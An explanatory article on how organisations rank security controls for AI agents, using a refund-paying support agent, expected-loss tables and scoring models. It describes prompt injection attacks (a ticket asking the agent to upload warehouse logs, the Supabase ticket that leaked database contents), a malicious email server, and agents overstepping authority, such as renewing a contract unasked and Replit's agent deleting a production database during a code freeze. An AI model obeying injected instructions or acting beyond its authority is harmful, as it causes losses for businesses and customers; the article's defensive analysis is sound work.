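# Which security controls for AI agents to put first: permissions, runtime protection or tool connections

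## What there is to secure in an AI agent, and why it has to be ranked

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. While a chatbot can tell a customer how refunds work, an agent can find the order, send the money back and write to the customer to confirm it. Organisations that run agents have to guard against both misuse by outsiders and the agents' own errors. Their security measures, known as controls, fall into three groups: narrowing what the agent has permission to do, checking and containing its actions as they happen, and vetting the outside software and instructions that people connect to it. Hardly any organisation can do all of this at once, so nearly all have to decide what to do first.

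### One refund, from ticket to payment

A customer-support agent at an online shop is a good running example because it reads what strangers write and can move money. *Guardrails for money movement*, a tutorial from the payments company Stripe, walks through a small working version that the software firm Portia AI built. The steps here mostly follow that tutorial.

A customer writes that the hoverboard she bought three days ago doesn't work, and asks for her money back. The ticket goes to a language model, which can only produce text, so the software around it has to look things up and pay any refund. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls this software the harness and defines it as the layer that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and an execution environment (the laptop, server or container where things run). The harness sends the model the ticket along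 with the shop's standing instructions. The model responds with a request, such as a search for the customer with this email address, and the harness runs the search and returns the result. This repeats until the model makes no more requests. OpenAI cautions that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from anything.

Each action the model can request is called a tool. The shop uses payment tools written by someone else. They come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that the agent's side first requests the server's list of tools and receives a name, a description and a schema of accepted arguments for each. To use a tool, it sends a call with the name and arguments filled in. The refund takes three calls in sequence: find the customer by email address,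 find her payment, and create a refund against that payment's identifier.

The payment service accepts only authorized calls, so each call carries a credential, a key or token that proves authority. The shop decides how much authority the credential grants. Stripe tells customers in its server documentation, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, to give an autonomous agent a key with only the permissions it needs. From December 2026, the server will refuse full-access secret keys.

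Whether the hoverboard qualifies for a refund depends on the shop's policy. Portia keeps the policy in a text file, but a shop could also put it in a skill. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads into its context. In the open format that Agent Skills documents, a skill is a folder containing a file of instructions. At startup, the agent loads only the skill's name and description. When a task matches the description, the agent reads the full instructions, follows them and runs any bundled code as needed.

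Portia's agent then pauses before the refund call, shows a person the request and the model's assessment, and continues only if that person types "y". Stripe can add a second pause, requiring someone to approve the refund in its dashboard within 24 hours. Once the refund has gone through, the agent finishes by emailing the customer.

### The three families, and a rule for the awkward cases

Permissions are the authority the agent holds. Runtime controls act at the moment of action. Connection vetting decides which code and text get in.

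In the refund task, a key that can create refunds but can't send payouts is a permission. If the key could also send payouts, which the task doesn't require, the permission would be overscoped. Runtime controls include Portia's pause before the refund, a sandbox that isolates the code an agent runs, an allowlist of outbound network addresses, and monitoring that can stop the agent midway. Vetting covers the decision to connect the payment company's own server rather than a lookalike from a public package index, and to keep it at a version somebody has reviewed.

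OpenAI divides the subject in much the same way, with separate chapters on identity and access, tools, and the runtime. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, a news report on a whitepaper by the vendor Noma Security, describes a different split into capabilities, autonomy and permissions. Noma's "capabilities" covers both vetting servers and preferring narrow tools to broad ones, so its categories don't correspond exactly to permissions, runtime protection and tool connections.

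Permissions and runtime controls are the easiest pair to confuse, since both can stop an agent from doing something. The difference would show if every check between the agent and the payment service were switched off. If a blocked refund then went through, a runtime control had been stopping it. If it still failed because the agent's key lacked the authority to issue refunds, the limit was a permission. A "read-only mode" for a database can be either. It is a permission if the database login itself can't write. But if the server has a full-access login and only rejects write requests, the mode is a runtime control, and a bug in the server or another route to the same login defeats it.

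Classifying a control by when it runs can also be misleading. *SkillGate* (2026) is about detecting malicious skill files at runtime, while a coding agent is in use. This counts as vetting under the rule above because the detector checks text entering the agent rather than actions the agent takes.

### How a server differs from a skill

Vetting has to cover both skills and the tools an agent connects to through MCP. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents and their harnesses, MCP standardises how an agent communicates with an external tool process, while skills standardise how it packages a unit of expertise.

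A call to an MCP server has a tool name and arguments of known types, and the shop can log both the call and the reply. The protocol's newest version, announced in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), makes calls even easier to supervise. It puts the tool name in a header of the web request, so a gateway (a checkpoint between agent and server) can allow or refuse a call without parsing the body.

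A skill leaves no comparable trail. Defenders can see it load, as Help Net Security reports from Noma's paper, but if a file later disappears, they can only guess whether a particular line of the skill caused the deletion. *No Attack Required* (2026) points out that a safety rule in a skill, such as a demand for explicit confirmation before deletion, is ordinary language, which different agents, or the same agent on different runs, may interpret differently. The rule can therefore fail even without an attacker.

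Skills are safer than servers in one respect, because they are usually static files that change only when someone updates them. A server on the "latest" setting fetches the newest package every time the agent loads it, so a harmless server can turn harmful overnight. The warning about skills comes from a company that sells agent security, but the mechanism it describes is easy to check against how the two formats work.

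The contrast is only partial. MCP servers also return text, and *SkillGate* observes that the protocol treats this text as data while the model treats it as instructions. Skills can also contain code. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, from Anthropic, which first developed the format, describes the company's model Claude running a bundled script without loading it into context. A reviewer who reads only the instructions would miss the script. The structured log has gaps too. Stripe handles refunds through a general tool called `stripe_api_write`, which also creates invoices and edits customer details. A gateway that checks only the tool name can't tell these actions apart, so the shop needs the arguments as well.

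### Three ways to lose money or data

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) gives the example of a customer who writes that, to debug his issue, the agent needs to pull all the logs from the data warehouses it can access, zip them and upload them to an address he supplies, which is his own. This attack is called prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. It works because the shop's instructions and the customer's words reach the model together as text, and models can't reliably tell instructions from information. The attacker can do this through a contact form, without breaking into anything.

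Losses can come from an outsider's instructions or from the agent's own mistakes. OpenAI imagines an agent that processes invoices, notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to keep working. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. Errico and colleagues distinguish this sort of event from software bugs and misconfiguration because every call is well formed and the agent breaks no written rule. Help Net Security reports a real case in which the coding agent of Replit, a software platform, deleted a production database with more than 1,200 executive records during a code freeze.

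The remaining cause is a compromised connection. Errico and colleagues report that an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark was sending attackers a blind copy of every message. If a support agent used that server, the attackers would get a copy of its emails even if the ticket was legitimate and the agent made the right decision and wrote to the right customer.

These causes can overlap, as when a tampered server returns text that steers the model. It still helps to distinguish them, because each family of controls works better against some causes than others. Vetting is the natural defence in the Postmark case. A narrower permission would have helped little, since the server's whole job was to send email, and an approver who inspected the agent's call would have seen nothing odd. But vetting doesn't prevent the agent from getting a refund wrong through a legitimate server.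 A limit on the payment key works whatever the cause, because if the key can't send payouts, neither an attacker nor an agent that makes a mistake can use it to send them. This is reasoning from how the parts fit together, and it doesn't show how often each cause occurs.

One well-documented case involves all three families. In 2025 researchers at General Analysis demonstrated an attack on the MCP server of Supabase, a database company. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) describes a developer asking a coding agent to list the latest support tickets. The agent reads the database through a role that bypasses row-level security, the rules that decide who may see which records. One ticket, from an attacker posing as a customer, contains instructions for the agent. The agent follows these, fetches private data from elsewhere in the database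 and writes it into a text field the attacker can see. Willison calls the underlying combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out.

The leak was a demonstration, not a theft, and Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that no customer had reported a leak of this kind. The company also denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, but conceded that the server ran with higher privileges in this case, which has much the same effect for the people in the leaked records.

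A control from any of the three families could have stopped the attack. If the agent's credential had covered only the tickets, the agent would have had no private data to fetch. A person approving each call could have refused the strange one, although Supabase warns that users tire of approving calls. A review before anyone connected the server could have kept it off live customer data, and Supabase prefers this remedy. The company had already tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and had experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content, but these only reduced the risk. The case makes it hard to rank the controls because there is no obvious way to divide the credit when any of the three could have prevented the same loss.

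### What exactly needs ranking

An organisation has to rank security controls because they take staff time, cost money and slow down work. OpenAI's guide ends with a checklist of seven first actions for security chiefs. The first item alone, an inventory of every agent with its owner, its purpose, the systems it can reach and the actions it can take, could occupy a small team for weeks. Gateways, log storage and outside reviews cost money. Every approval step takes somebody's attention, and OpenAI warns that controls that get in the way of legitimate work push people toward less governed alternatives. A badly chosen control can therefore leave an organisation less safe than before, which is a stronger reason to choose carefully than the budget is.

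Some people use "prioritising" to mean ranking risks, such as whether prompt injection is a bigger worry than a compromised server. Others mean ranking agents, and for this OpenAI offers a useful measure called the blast radius, which is the harm an agent could still do with its current controls in place. OpenAI's example is similar to the shop's. An agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. Requiring a person to approve each message limits what goes out by that route, but the agent has already read the records and might disclose them by another permitted path. The estimate should include both the limit and the remaining risk. By this measure, the refund agent plainly comes ahead of one that tidies up meeting notes.

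Ranking its agents tells a security team where to start, but the team also needs to rank the controls it could apply. It can't simply derive that ranking from a list of risks. The most serious risk may have no effective remedy at an acceptable price, while a cheap measure that slightly reduces five moderate risks may be worth more in total. Controls also overlap, as in the Supabase case, so the second one a team adopts may add much less than it would have alone. This is why controls are usually compared by how much each reduces expected loss, weighed against its cost.

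The shop might have to choose how one engineer spends her next two weeks. She could replace the payment key with one that can only create refunds, require approval for every refund above a certain sum, or review the servers and skills that her colleagues have connected without asking anyone.

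## How to rank controls when the budget is limited

Each of the engineer's three jobs should reduce the shop's expected yearly loss. If the shop could estimate each reduction, it could compare the reductions with one another and with the price of each job. It first needs to estimate the loss itself, broken into parts that the controls can affect.

### A formula for yearly loss

A loss path is a chain of events from a cause to a loss. The support agent has three of them: prompt injection, its own errors and a compromised connection. The expected loss on each path over a year is a product of five numbers:

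yearly loss = attempts or errors per year × chance the model goes along × chance the action is permitted × chance nothing stops it × cost of one loss

"Expected" means the long-run average, so a $500,000 loss that happens once in ten years counts as $50,000 a year. Each chance applies only if the earlier steps have happened. For example, the third number is the chance that the agent's credentials allow a harmful action once the model has tried it.

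Narrower permissions lower the third number, and runtime controls lower the fourth. Vetting mostly lowers the first, because a server that nobody connected can't become a source of attacks. The second number depends on the model, but it is 1 for the agent's own errors, because the model produced them, and for a compromised server, which can copy emails to an attacker whatever the model does.

Most of this approach comes from earlier work. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) builds on an established method called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which combines how often losses happen with how much they cost. FAIR calculates the frequency from the rate of threatening events and the target's susceptibility to them. The formula above splits susceptibility into three numbers, one for each family of controls to change. *Underwriting the Agent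 Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, similarly multiplies severity, probability and usage. Usage matters because an agent that handles ten times as many tickets has roughly ten times as many chances to make a mistake, even if its security stays the same.

### One support agent, three controls

All the figures in this example are invented, so nobody should use them for a real agent. They are round enough to check by hand.

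| Loss path | Attempts or errors a year | Model goes along | Permitted | Not stopped | Cost of one loss | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 20 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.8 | $200,000 | $96,000 |
| Agent's own errors | 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | $20,000 | $54,000 |
| Compromised connection | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | $500,000 | $27,000 |

The total is $177,000 a year. The agent's own errors cause nearly three losses a year, an injection succeeds about once every two years, and a compromised connection causes damage about once every 18 years. A team that ranked these paths by frequency would put errors first, although injection costs more.

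Narrowing permissions costs $60,000 and cuts every "permitted" figure by two thirds, which reduces the total loss by the same fraction, or $118,000. Runtime controls cost $50,000 and halve every "not stopped" figure, which saves $88,500. Vetting costs $15,000 and saves $45,600 in total. It cuts compromises by 80%, which saves $21,600. It also cuts injection attempts by 25%, which saves $24,000, because some hidden instructions reach the agent through connections that the shop can remove. Vetting does not reduce the agent's own errors.

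Per dollar spent, vetting wins easily. It saves $3.04 for each dollar, against $1.97 for permissions and $1.77 for runtime controls.

But the three savings add up to $252,100, about $75,000 more than the shop was going to lose. The sum counts some losses two or three times because more than one control would have prevented them, as in the Supabase case. Calculating the loss that remains under each combination of controls avoids this, and there are only eight combinations.

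| Controls bought | Cost | Loss remaining | Loss removed | Removed minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $177,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Vetting | $15,000 | $131,400 | $45,600 | $30,600 |
| Runtime | $50,000 | $88,500 | $88,500 | $38,500 |
| Permissions | $60,000 | $59,000 | $118,000 | $58,000 |
| Vetting and runtime | $65,000 | $65,700 | $111,300 | $46,300 |
| Vetting and permissions | $75,000 | $43,800 | $133,200 | $58,200 |
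| Runtime and permissions | $110,000 | $29,500 | $147,500 | $37,500 |
| All three | $125,000 | $21,900 | $155,100 | $30,100 |

Suppose the shop has $65,000 and ranks controls by savings per dollar. It buys vetting first, can't afford permissions with the remaining $50,000, and buys runtime controls instead. Together, these two controls remove $111,300 of loss. Permissions alone would have removed $118,000 and left $5,000 unspent.

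Now suppose it has already narrowed permissions. Runtime controls would halve the remaining $59,000, saving $29,500, which is less than they cost. They work as well as before, but there is less left for them to stop. A control's value is the loss it removes given the controls already in place, so a team can't look it up in a list.

This can leave a team worse off if it buys in the wrong order. With $50,000 in the first year, runtime controls are the best purchase. If the shop finds another $60,000 later, permissions would remove two thirds of the remaining $88,500 in losses, or $59,000. That is $1,000 less than they cost, so the shop would not buy them. Each decision is sensible by itself, but the shop ends up with a net gain of $38,500 instead of the $58,000 it could have had by waiting to buy permissions first. Adding vetting would raise the gain to $46,300, which is still less. Waiting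 also has a cost, because an unprotected agent keeps losing money in the meantime.

### Choosing a package

Computer scientists know this kind of choice as the knapsack problem, after a hiker who can carry only so much and wants the most useful load. *Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations* (2024) gives the standard form. There are $N$ objects, and object $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a reward $\mu_i$. The variable $\theta_i$ is 1 if the hiker packs the object and 0 if not, and the aim is to

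$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i=1}^{N} \theta_i \mu_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} \theta_i w_i \le W.$$

For a security team, the weights are costs and $W$ is the budget. A laptop can try every combination of twenty controls, since there are only about a million. No known method solves every large instance quickly, but the paper's solver solved its moderately sized network problems without difficulty.

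The main problem with the standard form is that it adds up fixed rewards, which counts some savings twice when controls overlap, as in the $252,100 figure above. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) avoids this by defining expected damage for a whole set of controls at once. It also lets a defender choose one level for each control, which suits agents well because work such as the $60,000 permissions project can be split up. The shop could replace the payment key this month and leave the database login until spring, and each would be a separate level with its own cost and saving.

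Some combinations of controls don't work because one control depends on another that is missing. For example, a rule that blocks calls by their arguments needs a gateway that can read the arguments. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Security Control Selection*, Léveillé and Jaskolka (2024) generate only the combinations that respect such dependencies, then treat the choice among them as a game between a defender with a budget and an attacker with a known profile.

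A plain knapsack model leaves out how attackers behave. *Optimizing Investments in Cyber Hygiene for Protecting Healthcare Users* (2020) uses one to pick safeguards for hospital staff and acknowledges this limitation. The shop's calculation fixes injection attempts at 20 a year, but people choose whether to make them. The narrower key may reduce the number of attempts if it makes the agent less profitable to attack. If it only closes the easiest route, attackers may concentrate on fraudulent refunds, which the agent is still authorized to pay. The agent's own errors don't depend on attackers' choices, so that part of the estimate should be steadier.

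In the hospital example, several packages also came out equally good, and the solver took the first. The shop's table has a near-tie between permissions alone at $58,000 and permissions plus vetting at $58,200. These figures are invented, so a $200 difference is no reason to prefer one package over the other. When packages tie, the team can choose on other grounds, such as which one it can finish sooner.

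*Structured but Fragile* (2026) tested whether chatbots can choose security controls within a budget. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude diagrams of possible attacks, lists of controls with their costs, and four budgets for each diagram. The models chose close to the best possible sets of controls on the four smallest diagrams but fell clearly short on larger ones. A short program that checks combinations is a safer choice than a chatbot when there are thirty controls to compare, while three are few enough to compare without help.

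### How much to spend in total

So far the budget has come from somewhere else. A well-known model asks how large it should be. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm with one set of information to protect. Let $v$ be the chance that an attack succeeds with no extra spending, and let $L$ be the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. The expected loss is then $vL$. If the firm spends $z$, the chance of success falls to $S(z,v)$, and the net benefit is

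$$[v - S(z,v)]\,L - z.$$

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar. This extends the last column of the shop's table to spending that can take any value.

Gordon and Loeb assume that an invulnerable information set stays invulnerable, that spending nothing leaves the risk unchanged, and that each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before, though the risk never reaches zero. They examine two families of curves that fit these assumptions, $S = v/(\alpha z+1)^{\beta}$ and $S = v^{\alpha z+1}$. Here $v$ is the probability of a breach with no spending, $S$ is the probability after spending $z$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how productive the spending is. For both families, the best amount to spend is always below $1/e$, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

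One of their cases shows why the figure is so low. It uses the first family with $\alpha = 0.00001$, $\beta = 1$, $L$ = $400,000 and an attack that is certain to succeed if the firm spends nothing. Spending $100,000 halves the chance of a breach and cuts the expected loss by $200,000. A second $100,000 would lower the chance to one third but cut the expected loss by only another $66,667. The firm should therefore stop at the first $100,000, a quarter of the $400,000 it originally expected to lose.

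For the second family, with the same $\alpha$ and $L$, it isn't worth spending anything when the vulnerability $v$ is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. At the high end, things are so exposed that a modest sum barely helps. Gordon and Loeb conclude that spending should depend on the reduction in expected loss rather than on the vulnerability.

The 37% figure has long been used as a rule of thumb. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to controls on agents' actions and advises keeping their total budget within a third of expected harm. That is more than the mathematics supports. Gordon and Loeb proved the limit for their two families of curves, mentioned that it extends to some others, and left open whether it held for every curve that meets their assumptions.

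Gordon and Loeb's limit of 37% of the expected loss does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson considers threats that a firm can remove completely for some price $b$. If the firm spends $z$, the probability of a breach falls from $v$ to $S = v(1-z/b)^k$, and it reaches zero once spending reaches $b$. When $k$ is large, the first dollars remove most of the risk and the limit is close to 37%. As $k$ falls towards 2, the limit rises towards 50%. Willemson shows that the end of the curve can be adjusted to meet all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions while the best investment is still nearly 50% of the expected loss. If he drops one technical condition on the curve's smoothness, $k$ can fall towards 1 and the limit rises towards 100%.

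This is because the curve is almost a straight line when $k$ is near 1, so the last dollar removes nearly as much risk as the first. If the first dollar was worth spending, nearly all the others are too, until the threat is gone.

Permissions can behave like this. Once the payment key can't send payouts, there is no remaining risk of payouts through that key that would cost more and more to reduce. A filter that looks for suspicious text fits Gordon and Loeb's model much better, since each improvement catches fewer new cases. So the 37% limit is probably least reliable for permission work. This conclusion rests on the shape of the curves, and Willemson warns that nobody has shown that Gordon and Loeb's two families of curves describe any real threat.

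Other assumptions also matter for agents. Gordon and Loeb assume there are no fixed costs, but a gateway has to be built before it protects anything. The shop's package with the highest net gain costs $75,000, or 42% of $177,000, which is more than the 37% limit of about $65,100. They also assume that the firm can't affect how often it is attacked. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and rewards, and finds that a sensible defender may spend as much as the entire potential loss. In its comparison, spending based on the original model is generally too low.

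Finally, the model assumes a firm that cares only about average losses, so losing $500,000 every 18 years or so counts the same for the shop as losing $27,000 a year. If a single $500,000 loss would close the business, the owners should pay more than the average to avoid it and rank vetting higher. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model for this reason.

The stopping rule still holds. The shop should keep adding controls as long as the next one prevents more loss than it costs, and no fixed percentage can replace that check.

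### When two controls fail together

In the package table, permissions alone leave a third of the loss, runtime controls alone leave half, and the two together leave a sixth. The combined figure is right only if runtime controls stop the same share of harmful actions after the permissions change as before it.

In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) score a control by dividing the chance of catastrophe without it by the chance with it. Permissions score 3 and runtime controls score 2, which multiply to a combined score of 6. They accept multiplication as an approximation when controls act on separate steps of a failure path. They say analysts have to model overlapping controls jointly to avoid counting the same protection twice.

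The underlying mathematics comes from research on backup systems. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, take two intrusion detectors, A and B, which miss a random attack with average probabilities $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. If the two work independently on any given attack, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = Q_A Q_B + \mathrm{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are each detector's chance of missing a particular attack. The covariance is positive when the attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative when A's hard cases are B's easy ones.

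Another invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose half of all attacks are plain and half are disguised. Two checks each miss 10% of the plain ones and 50% of the disguised ones, so each misses 30% on average. Together they miss 1% of the plain attacks and 25% of the disguised ones, or 13% overall, rather than the 9% that multiplying their averages would give. If the second check instead misses 50% of the plain attacks and 10% of the disguised ones, its average is still 30%, but the pair misses only 5%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the two best detectors may not make the best pair.

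*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks for agents miss the same actions. It tested a set of fixed rules and several "judges" (language models that read a proposed action and give a verdict) on 560 actions that a runtime control should block, such as deleting a production database. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.4% of the actions, and the measured figure was 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% should by the same calculation have both missed 1.1%, but they both missed 5.2%, nearly five times as many.

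So a second judge adds much less than its score suggests, and buying it from another vendor didn't clearly help. Yang also found that an extra pack of rules for cloud systems caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through, even though it cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth, which would look like a solid improvement on a product sheet.

The good result for rules plus a judge should be treated with caution. No attacker in the study adapted to the checks, and anyone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. The rules missed 53% of one set of cases outside the range they usually cover. Yang states that the data don't establish independence even for the pairs that looked independent. Both kinds of check are runtime controls, so the study doesn't show how the shop's permissions and runtime controls overlap.

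Sometimes a single fault disables both layers. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, explains why even a rare shared fault can cause most of the combined failures. Suppose two barriers fail independently, each 5% of the time, so both fail together 0.25% of the time. If there is also a 1% chance of a fault that defeats both, such as the loss of a shared power supply, the combined failure rate rises to about 1.25%. Four fifths of that comes from the shared fault, so improving either barrier alone would hardly help.

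Many of an agent's controls depend on the same component and can fail together. The person who approves refunds for Portia's agent relies partly on the model's own assessment, so a hidden instruction that steers the model can also mislead the approver. Similarly, if a gateway both filters calls and holds the payment key, an attacker who takes it over gets past the filter and obtains the key.

A team can learn how well its controls work together only by testing them together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested combinations of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Predictions based on testing each defence alone were too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to judge. They also understated how often ordinary users' requests would be wrongly refused, with a predicted rate of 60% and an actual rate of 83%. For the shop,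 wrongly blocked refunds count against a control, but the package table leaves them out.

This changes the earlier conclusion about runtime controls. Narrower permissions remove two thirds of the shop's losses, mainly from actions outside the agent's job, such as payouts and bulk exports. The remaining third comes from actions the agent must be able to take, such as paying refunds. Suppose runtime controls prevent 60% of the losses that narrower permissions would remove and 30% of the rest. On their own, they halve the total loss, but after the permissions change they save only $17,700. If they instead prevent 30% of the first group and 90% of the second, they still halve the total loss on their own, but they save $53,100 after the permissions change, which is more than their $50,000 price.

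A 90% success rate is a demanding requirement, but the direction is still useful for choosing between runtime controls. A rule that blocks payouts mostly repeats what the narrower key already does. Human approval for refunds above a certain sum adds protection that the key can't provide, because the key has to allow refunds.

### If the numbers are guesses

One objection to this method is that nobody knows the inputs. A shop is unlikely to know that it faces 20 injection attempts a year, or that 5% of them succeed against its model. If all five inputs are guesses, the dollar figure it gets by multiplying them is also a guess.

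Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to find the probabilities in their model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that insurers have yet to develop tables of how often agents cause losses, and that such tables will probably go out of date quickly. Published tests of defences aren't enough on their own to rank controls. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that only 18 of the papers it examined, a fifth of the total, reported security, speed, usefulness and cost together. It warns that ranking the systems by their results would be uninformative because they solve different problems on different workloads.

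Ranking controls without numbers also relies on guesses. A team that puts permissions first because they feel important has made assumptions about frequency and cost without writing them down. Scoring systems and risk matrices, which replace numbers with ratings, rely on guesses too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that a prediction containing a word like "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than one containing a number, and so does less to improve the next estimate. These are fair reasons to write numbers down, but doing so doesn't make them accurate.

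Littlewood and Strigini argue that a probability model can be useful without accurate inputs, because a statement like "design A is more reliable than design B" may hold over a wide range of input values. You can test this by changing the inputs until the decision changes, then judging whether those values are plausible.

Start with the size of the total loss. If the true figure on every path is twice the estimate, or half of it, every control's saving doubles or halves too. The order of the three savings stays the same. What changes is how many controls are worth buying. With no fixed budget and the same mix of losses, the best choice in the example is:

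- nothing, if the yearly loss is below about $58,000
- vetting alone, from there to about $110,000
- permissions alone, up to about $175,000
- permissions and vetting, up to about $404,000
- all three, above that

A shop therefore doesn't need to know whether it loses $200,000 or $350,000 a year, because both figures lead to the same purchase. It does need a better estimate if it can't tell $50,000 from $500,000, because the best purchase changes between those figures. The $177,000 estimate is almost exactly at a point where the best purchase changes, which explains the $200 near-tie.

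Vetting ranks first per dollar as long as it prevents more than about 8% of injection attempts, well below the 25% assumed in the example. Even if it prevented none, its effect on compromised connections would save $21,600 at a cost of $15,000. The case against adding runtime controls to narrower permissions is also fairly robust to the assumption about how effective runtime controls are. These controls would have to stop about 85% of what remains, rather than the assumed 50%, to pay for themselves.

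The $65,000 choice is another matter. Permissions beat vetting plus runtime controls by $118,000 to $111,300, and that order flips if any one of these is true:

- permissions cut the "permitted" figures by less than 63%, where the example assumed 67%
- runtime controls stop more than 55% of harmful actions, where it assumed 50%
- a connection turns hostile about once in five years, where it assumed once in ten

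Nobody can estimate these values to within a few percentage points, so the comparison can't reliably show which package to buy. It still shows that the best ratio doesn't guarantee the best package.

The Postmark case, a real incident, gives a more specific reason to doubt it. The example assumes that narrower permissions cut losses from compromised connections by two thirds, as they do all other losses, but neither narrower permissions nor an approval step would have helped much there. If neither permissions nor runtime controls reduce losses from compromised connections at all, permissions remove $100,000 and the other package removes $108,600, so the order reverses again.

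A test like this also shows which guess is most worth improving. A more precise figure for the cost of a data leak would rarely change what the shop buys, but the estimate of how much narrower permissions reduce risk matters a great deal. The engineer can easily work out part of that estimate by listing everything the payment key allows, crossing out what refunds don't need, and asking how much money each crossed-out permission could have moved. The shop's logs would show how often the agent has used any of those permissions, and whether anyone noticed when it did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the related point that an organisation that can't reconstruct what its agents did can't know what its controls are worth.

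## Expert scoring systems and ranked lists

A team that can't estimate its own losses can rely on the judgement of specialists, who have published scoring formulas, ranked lists of risks, graded lists of controls and short sets of questions for AI agents. Some of these rank weaknesses and others rank agents or controls, so a team needs to know what a list ranks before using it.

### Scoring one weakness out of ten

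In March 2026 OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, released version 0.8 of AIVSS, a scoring system for weaknesses in AI agents. AIVSS starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. A CVSS base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires, and how much it damages the system's secrecy, accuracy and availability. CVSS version 4.0, which AIVSS requires, rates damage to connected systems separately.

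AIVSS then raises the base score, because the same flaw can do more harm in an agent. OWASP's example is a flaw that lets an attacker query a database. In a reporting tool that is dangerous, but an agent could also interpret the results and email them to a competitor. The formula is

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[B + (10 - B)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T\right]\times M$$

$B$ is the base score and $10-B$ is the gap between it and the maximum. $F$, the sum of ten factors that describe the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, determines how much of the gap the agent's features fill. $T$ is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack, and 0.50 if the weakness is only theoretical. $M$ is 1.00 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation, and 0.67 with strong mitigation that the team has validated.

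Take the weakness that a customer can hide instructions in a support ticket. Suppose the shop's agent has a full-access payment key and pays refunds without approval. The attacker needs only an ordinary customer account and an internet connection, and the agent can read, change or disrupt anything in the payment account. One of OWASP's worked examples has the same CVSS settings and a base score of 8.7. The ten factors might look like this:

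| Factor | What scores a full 1.0 | Support agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production without a person's agreement | 1.0 | Pays refunds unsupervised |
| Tools | Broad, powerful tools | 1.0 | Holds a full-access key |
| Language | Plain-language prompts drive its actions | 1.0 | Acts on what tickets say |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions | 0.5 | Looks only at the ticket and the customer's record |
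| Non-determinism | Highly variable behaviour with weak guards | 1.0 | May treat identical tickets differently |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | Logs show its calls but not its reasons |
| Persistence | Long-term memory across sessions | 0.5 | Remembers only the current ticket |
| Identity | Switches roles while running | 0 | Has one fixed account |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 | Works alone |
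| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or run code it writes | 0 | Has a fixed set-up |

The factors add up to 5.5. The gap is 1.3, and 1.3 × 0.55 × 0.97 is 0.69. Adding the base gives 9.39, so the final score with no mitigation is 9.4. OWASP rates scores of 9.0 and above Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium and anything lower Low.

If the shop required approval for every action and limited the agent to a few tools, the factors would fall to 4.0 but the score only to 9.2. A narrower key should also lower the base score, since the agent could then do less damage. The mitigation grade, which has three levels, has a much larger effect. Partial mitigation brings the original 9.4 down to 7.8, and strong mitigation to 6.3. The formula caps scores at 8.3 with partial mitigation and 6.7 with strong mitigation, so a weakness with either grade cannot be rated Critical.

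OWASP describes the 0.67 as a provisional value that the scoring system's designers agreed on and will adjust as organisations report results. At that value, no set of controls can lower a score by more than a third. The three controls in the invented shop example removed 88% of its losses, so an AIVSS score can't replace the loss figures in the package table.

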